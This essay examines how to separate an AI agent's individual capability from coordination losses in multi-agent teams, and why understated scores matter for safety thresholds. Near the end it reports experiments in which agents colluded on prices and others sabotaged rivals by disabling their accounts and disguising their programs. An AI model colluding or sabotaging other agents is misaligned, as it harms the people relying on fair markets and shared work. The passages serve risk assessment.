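Counting the tasks on which both solo runs succeed is safer than multiplying the two success rates, because some tasks are hard for both agents. If two agents each succeed on the same 70% of tasks, both parts should be ready in 70% of tasks, not the 49% that multiplying gives. A team that succeeds on 25% of tasks then falls 64% short of what it could have delivered, whereas the shortfall would be 49% if the successes were independent.

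Testing one agent alone on the whole task, as Sage did in the AI Village, can't replace these runs, because an agent that can build either part may still run out of tokens when it has to build both.

### Changing partners at random

A solo run doesn't show how an agent affects its teammates. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, measured this effect in people by repeatedly assigning them to new teams. Participants first worked alone on three tasks: memorising words, images and stories; finding the highest value of an unknown function; and recognising patterns in shapes. They then did similar tasks in random groups of three, joining up to four groups each. The final sample had 255 people and 343 groups.

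Weidmann and Deming predicted each group's score from its members' solo scores. A group that beat its prediction might have had an unusually helpful member, or its three members might have got on well. One group's score can't distinguish these explanations, but if several groups with the same member beat their predictions, that member is probably the reason. Each participant's "team player index" was the average amount by which their groups beat or missed their predictions.

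A person one standard deviation higher on the index raised group performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% as much as the same difference in skill at the task. The index was unrelated to IQ and weakly correlated (0.16) with skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The ability to improve a team's performance therefore seems to be partly separate from skill at the task. The evidence that the index predicts performance on new tasks is weaker. In the planned test on a code-breaking task, groups with a higher average index did better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

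Four groups per person is also too few to rate anyone precisely. Evaluators can rate AI agents much more precisely because they can restart an agent with no memory of its earlier partners and assign it to hundreds of teams.

Even unlimited reassignment would leave something out, however. Suppose three agents work in pairs. A and B score 50, A and C score 70, and B and C score 60. If a pair's score is the sum of what its members contribute, A contributes 30, B 20 and C 40. But the same scores fit contributions of 35, 25 and 45 if every pair also loses 10 points to poor coordination:

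35 + 25 − 10 = 50  
35 + 45 − 10 = 70  
25 + 45 − 10 = 60

Both solutions put C 10 points above A and A 10 points above B. Evaluators can therefore use reassignment to rank agents by their contribution, but they also need solo scores because reassignment can't detect a loss that affects every team equally.

### Removing one member and sharing out the credit

Another approach is to remove one agent and see how the team's score changes. Suppose agent A scores 60 points alone, agent B scores 20 alone, and together they score 50. Removing A lowers the score to 20, so A contributes 30. Removing B raises it to 60, so B contributes −10. These figures are useful for deciding whether to keep B on the team, but they are poor measures of ability. If two agents each score 80 alone and also 80 together, removing either one changes nothing, so each contributes zero even though it can match the team's score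 alone.

The contributions of A and B also add up to only 20, although the team scored 50. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the whole score among the members. It imagines them joining the team one at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
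| A, then B | 60 | −10 | 50 |
| B, then A | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Average | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The method credits A with 45 points and B with 5. Each figure is 15 points below what the agent scores alone. With two agents, the Shapley value is always the solo score plus half the difference between the team's score and the sum of the solo scores. For A, this is

60 + ½ × (50 − 60 − 20) = 45

The method splits the 30-point shortfall equally between the two agents, even if B caused all of it by overwriting A's files. It can also overstate both agents' abilities. If A and B scored 100 together, it would credit A with 70 and B with 30, each 10 points above that agent's solo score.

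The Shapley value measures an agent's contribution to a particular team, so even a fair division of credit can misstate the agent's capability. Calculating it exactly requires every member's solo score, which already measures directly what each agent can do alone. Ten agents can form 1,023 possible teams, so evaluators would usually have to estimate the value from a sample of them.

### Reading the logs to assign blame

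The methods described so far all require extra runs. Reading the logs of failed runs to work out which agent was at fault would be cheaper. Researchers have tried to automate this with language models, often testing them on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent runs. In each run, annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

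Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, compared eight methods on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and a larger successor. Their own method has a model work out which earlier messages each step relied on and check whether the step used them faithfully, before it picks the decisive error. It had the highest average accuracy, but its results varied widely:

| Failed runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
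|---|---|---|
| Natural failures, hand-built team | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Natural failures, automatically built teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Injected errors, Magentic-One | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Injected errors, DyLAN | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Injected errors, MetaGPT | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average | 66.8% | 57.6% |

*Who&When Pro* (2026) created the runs with injected errors by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting a mistake. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the mistakes that changed the outcome to failure, so the cause of each failure is known for certain. The hand-built team in the first row is also a version of Magentic-One, but the method found the decisive step in only 31% of its natural failures, compared with 81% of the injected ones. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap, but an artificial error is probably also easier to spot than one that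 develops gradually. The 31% figure is the better guide to how the method would perform on logs from a real shared workspace.

Even a judge that is usually right can make two very different agents look alike. Suppose a team of two fails 75 times, with A at fault in 60 failures and B in 15. A judge that names the right agent two thirds of the time would blame A for about 45 failures and B for 30, since

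60 × ⅔ + 15 × ⅓ = 45

A caused four times as many failures as B, but the judge's count puts it at only one and a half times as many.

More complete logs make it easier to identify which component caused a team's failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with the full inputs and outputs of each component. Given these logs and the correct answer to each task, their main method identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, leaving only the outputs, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. Many evaluators save only the messages and final files, which makes it much harder to tell which component was responsible.

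People also disagree about which agent is to blame for a failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. The first agent made the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. But under Chen and colleagues' rules, the checker is responsible, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start by searching the web blamed a different step from one who thought it acceptable to start by writing code.

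In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks understated how well language models identify the agent responsible for a team's failure, because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. That is a good reason to distrust the lowest published figures, such as the accuracy of under 10% that *AgenTracer* (2026) reports for leading reasoning models. If more than one answer is acceptable, blame is also a less useful measure of ability, because an agent's failure count depends on which approach the evaluator considers right.

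Human labelers may also place an error too late in a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 88 of the Who&When runs and found that in 37 the fault arose before the step labeled decisive. In a shared workspace, that could mean blaming the agent that acted on a false claim rather than the one that made it.

Models do better at deciding whether the agent or the task itself caused a failure. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes an automated judge that can run code and tests to investigate a failed programming task. Its agreement with human verdicts was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while human annotators' agreement with one another was 0.93. Such a judge could help find faulty tests like those in CooperBench, which lower an agent's score whether or not it has a partner.

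### Re-running a failure with one thing changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can separate a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. They want researchers to save the state of a run partway through, change one thing the agent sees, and let the run continue.

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a false message from agent A made agent B fail. The evaluator restores the workspace to the moment before B read the message, then lets B continue 20 times with the original message and 20 times with a corrected one. If B succeeds 4 times with the original and 15 times with the correction, the message was probably a cause of the failure. The 20 runs with the original message matter because an agent's results vary between attempts, so a single successful rerun could be luck.

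If A also damaged files, the evaluator has to restore them as well as correct the message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment called ChainSWE in which agents repaired a series of bugs in one program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers put the program into a correct state before each repair, but only 36.5% when they had to work with the code as earlier repairs had left it. An evaluator who saw only the lower figure would underestimate how well the agents can fix a bug in sound code.

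A restored run can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then compared restored copies with the original run. When tools failed 20% of the time, copies of 20 of the 24 states behaved differently from the original because the saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once that position was included, all 24 matched. The final grades were the same either way, and the test used a fixed program rather than a language model, so it doesn't show how much such errors would distort an estimate of an agent's ability.

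### Scoring basic skill and coordination separately

A test can also be designed to score individual skill and teamwork separately from the start. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, introduced ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The base score covers ordinary achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe. The coordination score covers achievements that need joint action, such as several agents mining the same rock at the same moment. Each is a percentage of the maximum for its own category. At the hardest setting, teams of three copies of one model scored as follows, with a team of three people for comparison:

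| Team | Base score | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Three people (one session) | 24.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score of the 13 models but tied for tenth on coordination. A single combined score would have hidden that contrast. When Tessera and colleagues stopped the agents from sending messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its base score fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%.

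The base score still doesn't measure individual capability, because agents earn it with other agents present. Tessera and colleagues tested this with Gemma 4 31B. One agent alone in the same world had a base score of 12.8%, while a team of three in the full game scored 7.3%, which is 43% lower. The team scored lower even though an achievement counts if any member unlocks it.

Some of that drop came from the game itself, since the full version makes some ordinary jobs harder for an agent outside its assigned role. In a simpler version without roles or joint tasks, the team scored 11.4%, too close to 12.8% to be sure of any loss. The agents' attention to joint tasks may explain another part. When Tessera and colleagues left out the rules and hints about coordination, the team's base score in the full game was 10.1% and its coordination score was 0.7%. Including them raised the coordination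 score to 8.8%, while the base score fell to 7.3%, although the uncertainty ranges for the two base scores overlap.

A team's scores also depend on which models are partnered and which roles they play. Six teams that combined different models averaged 3.3 points lower on coordination and 1.1 points higher on base scores than the same models did with copies of themselves. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after the roles rotated and Gemini became the miner. An evaluator who reassigns partners at random should therefore reassign roles as well.

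### A minimum design

For a task with two parts, an evaluator needs at least three kinds of run: each agent alone on its own part, one agent alone on the whole task, and the two agents together. All runs should use the same tasks and tools and start with fresh memory, and the single agent doing the whole task should get the same total compute as the team. In the team runs, the evaluator should test each part separately before testing the combination.

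Suppose each of two agents completes its part in 70% of tasks when working alone and 60% when working in the team. Both agents complete their parts in 36% of the team's tasks, and the combined program works in 25%. Working together lowered each agent's success rate on its own part by 10 percentage points, and clashes between the parts then broke the program in about 31% of the tasks where both were complete. Neither effect can be calculated from the team's 25% success rate alone.

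A small test can't detect small effects. With 100 runs per condition and success rates near 50%, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 14 points. Reducing that to 5 points takes nearly 800 runs per condition. Using the same tasks in both conditions usually reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out.

To judge an agent as a teammate, the evaluator also has to vary its partners and roles at random. Saving every agent's inputs and regular copies of the workspace helps explain why a team fails, because the evaluator can then re-run a random sample of failures with the suspected cause removed. An evaluator who can make only one addition to an existing team test should run each agent alone on its own part, since the other methods can't replace that measurement.

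## What this means for assessing risk

AI developers test models partly to find out whether the models could help someone cause serious harm, and the results affect which safeguards a model is released with. A test that understates what a model can do could lead a developer to release it with too few safeguards.

### From a test score to a decision

Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards a model would need at each, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

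A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model with only its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under a rule like this, underestimating a model's capabilities can directly lead a company to omit a safeguard it would otherwise have added.

Test scores now determine decisions less directly. Anthropic writes in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It weighs test results alongside other evidence and publishes a risk report every three to six months. The other evidence can matter more than scores. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because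 of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

Even so, part of the case for safety depends on what models can't do. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation the report lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

Suppose a developer will add strong safeguards to any model that can complete at least half of a set of hard cybersecurity tasks. One agent working alone completes 60%. Two agents in a shared workspace complete 42%, because they overwrite each other's files and act on each other's mistakes. If the developer tests only the pair, it will release the model without the safeguards, and anyone will be able to run a single agent that exceeds the threshold.

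A bigger test of the same kind would make the developer more confident of the wrong conclusion. With 100 tasks, the team's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so 50% is still just within range and a careful developer might hesitate. With 400 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 5 points, and 50% falls outside it.

The opposite mistake, adding safeguards that a model doesn't need, is usually cheaper. If a missed danger costs 20 times as much as unnecessary safeguards, and *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are worth adding when

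20*p* > 1 − *p*

which is true for any *p* above 1/21, or about 5%. Caution still has a price. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that want to use the model for beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Every unnecessary safeguard puts some legitimate users through a process like that.

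A developer that has only a team result could act at a lower score to allow for coordination loss. If teams lose a share *L* of the solo score, a threshold of 50% for one agent corresponds to a team score of 50% × (1 − *L*). But *L* varies too much for this to work well, and running one agent alone gives a much better answer. On CooperBench, pairs lost from less than a tenth of the solo rate to 61% of it, so the developer would have to act at a team score between 45% and 20%. Acting at 20% would catch nearly every dangerous model. It would also catch a model whose pairs score 22% after losing only a tenth of the solo rate, although that model would score about 24% alone, less than half the threshold.

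### What the rules ask evaluators to test

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, covers the most advanced models and requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as under-elicitation, where tests fail to bring out a model's full ability.

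The Code also sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Evaluators must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in a given scenario, and they must match its expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. Neither standard specifies a number of agents. The first is a reason to test a well-organised team of agents if a plausible attacker has the skill to run one, and the second is a reason to do so if the developer sells a product in which many agents work together.

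According to the Code, testers need enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find software bugs that artificially lower a capability estimate. A clash between two agents can lower the estimate of one agent's ability in much the same way, so it would be reasonable to look for clashes too, although the Code doesn't mention them in that passage.

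Understated scores could also make a model wrongly appear exempt from independent external testing under the Code. A developer may skip this testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Suppose the earlier model scored 50% when tested alone, and the new one scores 45% in a team but would score 65% alone. The new model would seem to meet the condition. The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds for thinking that the new model is riskier, so one flawed comparison shouldn't be enough to qualify.

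### What companies report

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's standard with what eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported about elicitation. The institute is a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Its examples include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and "pass@5" scoring in some tests about weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 20% chance and the attempts are independent, the score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This can reveal ability that a single attempt would miss, and the attempts can't interfere with one another because they run separately.

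The comparison covers GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have replaced. It also includes only what companies chose to report, so a developer may have done more elicitation than it shows.

Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with teams of human experts who used the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. In two scenarios, 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. These problems may have lowered the scores, just as a shared machine that runs out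 of memory lowers the score of a team of agents.

Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents, agrees with the decision but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He also wants to know what score would cross the threshold.

These examples are too few to show whether most threshold tests use a single agent, and the Code permits either approach. When evaluators test one agent at a time, clashes between agents in public multi-agent experiments can't lower the official score. Those experiments would then mislead the public and forecasters more than they mislead the people deciding on a release.

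### Public opinion and forecasts

Sage wants the AI Village to inform public understanding of what AI can do. Tekofsky calls it "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment", because it shows that something can happen but not how often. A success in the Village is therefore more informative than a failure. The agents attracted 98 subscribers to a blog, which proved that AI agents could do so. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale, but the model may still be capable of it.

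Tekofsky writes in her summary of 2025 that the agents are improving fast, and she expects another leap if 2026 resembles 2025. Someone who watches agents spend days looking for a contact list that never existed could still easily conclude that AI agents are harmless, though this is a guess about how viewers react.

Public demonstrations, by contrast, can lead readers to overestimate what a single agent can do. In the opening paragraphs of its announcement, Anthropic lists a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours among the achievements of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A reader could assume that one agent produced the proof, but it was the work of a team of 1,000 agents.

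The effect on forecasts is easier to calculate. Suppose the length of the jobs that one agent can finish doubles every six months, and a shared workspace always shows half of the true length. The growth rate will look right, but a forecaster who extends the trend will expect any given level six months too late. More generally, if the shared workspace hides a share *L* of the true length, the forecast is late by

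doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − *L*))

For a loss of 30%, this is about half a doubling time, or three months.

The error changes direction if agents also get better at working together. Suppose that over one year the loss shrinks from half to a tenth and the true length of the jobs grows fourfold. The measured length then grows by 4 × 0.9 / 0.5, or 7.2 times. A forecaster who extended that trend would soon predict dangerous abilities too early, because part of the growth came from shrinking a loss that can't fall below zero.

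Forecasts like these can inform formal decisions. Under the Code, developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and they may use surveys and forecasts from others in making that estimate. The Code also lists literature reviews and forecasts of general trends as ways to gather information about a risk. A developer could therefore test every model alone and still plan its safeguards around a date derived from multi-agent results.

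### What solo tests miss

A solo test can also understate the danger, because some people will run many agents at once. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, a team of 45 agents that could look anywhere found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents confined to the core code found 21 using 6.5 million.

Anthropic reports that the team found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 after 6.5 million tokens, about half of them in the core code. The separate agents found 21. Most of the gap between 266 and 21 therefore came from a longer run and a wider search.

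The overlap between the two searches gives a rough idea of how many flaws each one missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate an animal population: they mark the animals they catch, then check how many in a second catch are already marked. In the core code, the team found about 133 flaws, including 12 (57%) of the 21 that the separate agents found. If all flaws were equally easy to find, the core code would contain about 133 / 0.57 = 233 flaws that these agents could find, and the separate agents found 9% of them. The true total is probably higher, because some flaws are easier to find than others and the easy ones tend to turn up in both searches.

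A result of 21 flaws would therefore have been a poor guide to what someone could find with the same model. But the agents may not have needed to work as a team to find more. Separate agents with more tokens and the freedom to look anywhere might have done as well, but Anthropic reports no such run. Its standard method is still to run separate agents in parallel, though it expects teams to become more effective, because agents in the 45-agent team built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

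The choice of model also made a large difference. A team running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, compared with 266 for Claude Mythos Preview. Organisation can't make up for a lack of ability on a task like this, because each agent still has to be able to recognise a flaw.

Teams have also beaten single agents at searching the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. According to Natural 20's newsletter summary, *mythos 5 just got released*, a system of several agents working in parallel scored 93.3%, more than any single-agent version. The multi-agent systems also scored higher in the same amount of time.

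A group of agents may score higher because it can use more tokens in the same time. The reason hardly matters for assessing misuse, since someone who can pay for those tokens gets the higher score either way.

Some dangers, such as collusion, require more than one agent, so they can't appear in a solo test. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game as competing sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

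In the test where three agents had to rewrite one program in different languages, every model Anthropic tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work. Some agents disabled the others' accounts or disguised their own programs. An agent working alone on the same job would have had no rival to sabotage, so it might have shown no misbehavior.

### Is coordination part of capability?

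Khatua and colleagues treat coordination as a separate ability that current agents lack. They argue that protocols imposed from outside "mask rather than solve" the problem. If they are right, a pair's failure on CooperBench reflects a real limit of the model, and software that assigns files and checks every merge only hides that limit.

Khatua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may be part of the reason agents doubt what their partners tell them. Developers train models to require evidence before accepting a claim, which is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead the model. But an agent that works on its own copy of a program can't check what its partner has changed, so it has to rely on what the partner says. The researchers also tried improving the prompt, which helped only slightly.

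The successful runs fit less well with the idea that the agents lack the ability. In a few of them, agents agreed on who would do what, divided a file by line numbers, or offered a partner two complete plans to choose from, all without being told to. Khatua and colleagues conclude that "the underlying capability exists" and that the difficulty is making it reliable.

The opposing view is that poor coordination is an obstacle that better organisation can remove, like a missing tool. Evaluators routinely give models a command line, and nobody would say that it masks an inability to run programs. Two results are good evidence for this view, and neither required changing the models. Rules about review and merging more than doubled the score of Claude Opus 4.6 pairs on a set of CooperBench tasks, and groups that failed almost every hidden-profile task solved nearly all of them once each agent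 had to reveal what it knew.

However, an organiser can do part of the agents' thinking for them. The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in just over a day started with a list of intermediate statements from Anthropic, and dividing a problem well can be the hardest part of solving it. If an evaluator supplies a plan that only an expert could write, the score reflects the expert's work as well as the model's.

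The risk therefore depends on whether the people in a given scenario could supply the organisation themselves. The Code's standard for elicitation already reflects this by requiring evaluators to match the skills of plausible misusers. The test should include a free platform that anyone can install, but it should include a plan that took specialists months to write only if those misusers could get hold of such specialists.

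The two views also imply different timing. If agents lack the ability to coordinate, the danger from large teams should grow as developers release models with better training. If they only lack organisation, the danger could jump suddenly when somebody publishes better software for running teams, even if the models don't change. Tests before a model's release would miss that jump. The Code requires developers to keep gathering information about a model after its release, and one method it suggests, watching public software repositories, might detect such software.

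### Matching the test to the question

A bad result in a shared workspace can be almost irrelevant to one risk and direct evidence of another.

| Question | Suitable test | What a poor result in a shared workspace shows |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse a single agent? | One agent with good tools and plenty of time and tokens | Very little |
| Could someone organise many agents to do harm? | A team with the best organisation that a misuser could supply, as well as solo runs | That one way of organising the agents failed |
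| What happens when agents of different owners meet? | Different models, with separate instructions and no common plan | That such meetings can go badly |

A misuser can choose whichever arrangement works best, so evaluators should compare the highest score with the threshold. In the cybersecurity example, one agent completes 60% of the tasks and an unplanned pair completes 42%. Suppose a well-organised team completes 71%. If the threshold were 65%, testing only the single agent and the unplanned pair would miss the danger. Picking the highest of several scores favours lucky runs, so evaluators should repeat the best arrangement on new tasks before relying on its score.

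One of Anthropic's thresholds is about a workforce of agents. The company would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. For the first condition, testing agents alone could make the models look more dangerous than they are, since a thousand skilled agents that can't share a codebase wouldn't replace a research staff. If a team of agents fails today, that is fair evidence that the models can't yet replace the staff, but it may soon be out of date if the agents only need better organisation.

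The second condition concerns the result for the company as a whole, including any time its agents waste getting in each other's way. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was making AI research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that its models have not reached this threshold. The estimate is close to a doubling, but it may not measure the same thing, because Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

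When agents meet without a plan, poor coordination is no longer a reason to think a model is safer than it looks. The Code lists conflict, poor coordination and collusion with other AI systems as possible sources of serious risk. A clash that lowers a team's score in a programming test could be the accident the evaluator wants to prevent if it happened in a real booking system or power company. Such accidents may not become rarer as models improve. Anthropic found that its more capable models did not always cooperate better and could take forceful action more quickly.

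Testing one agent many times can't show how bad such an accident might be, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistake together. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of making a harmful mistake in the same situation. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more make it at once is less than one in a million, but if they all behave identically, there is a 1% chance that all 100 make it. Testing one agent alone would show a 1% failure rate in both cases. Real agents probably fall in between. Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to vary more than the ones it tested, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave far more alike than people would.
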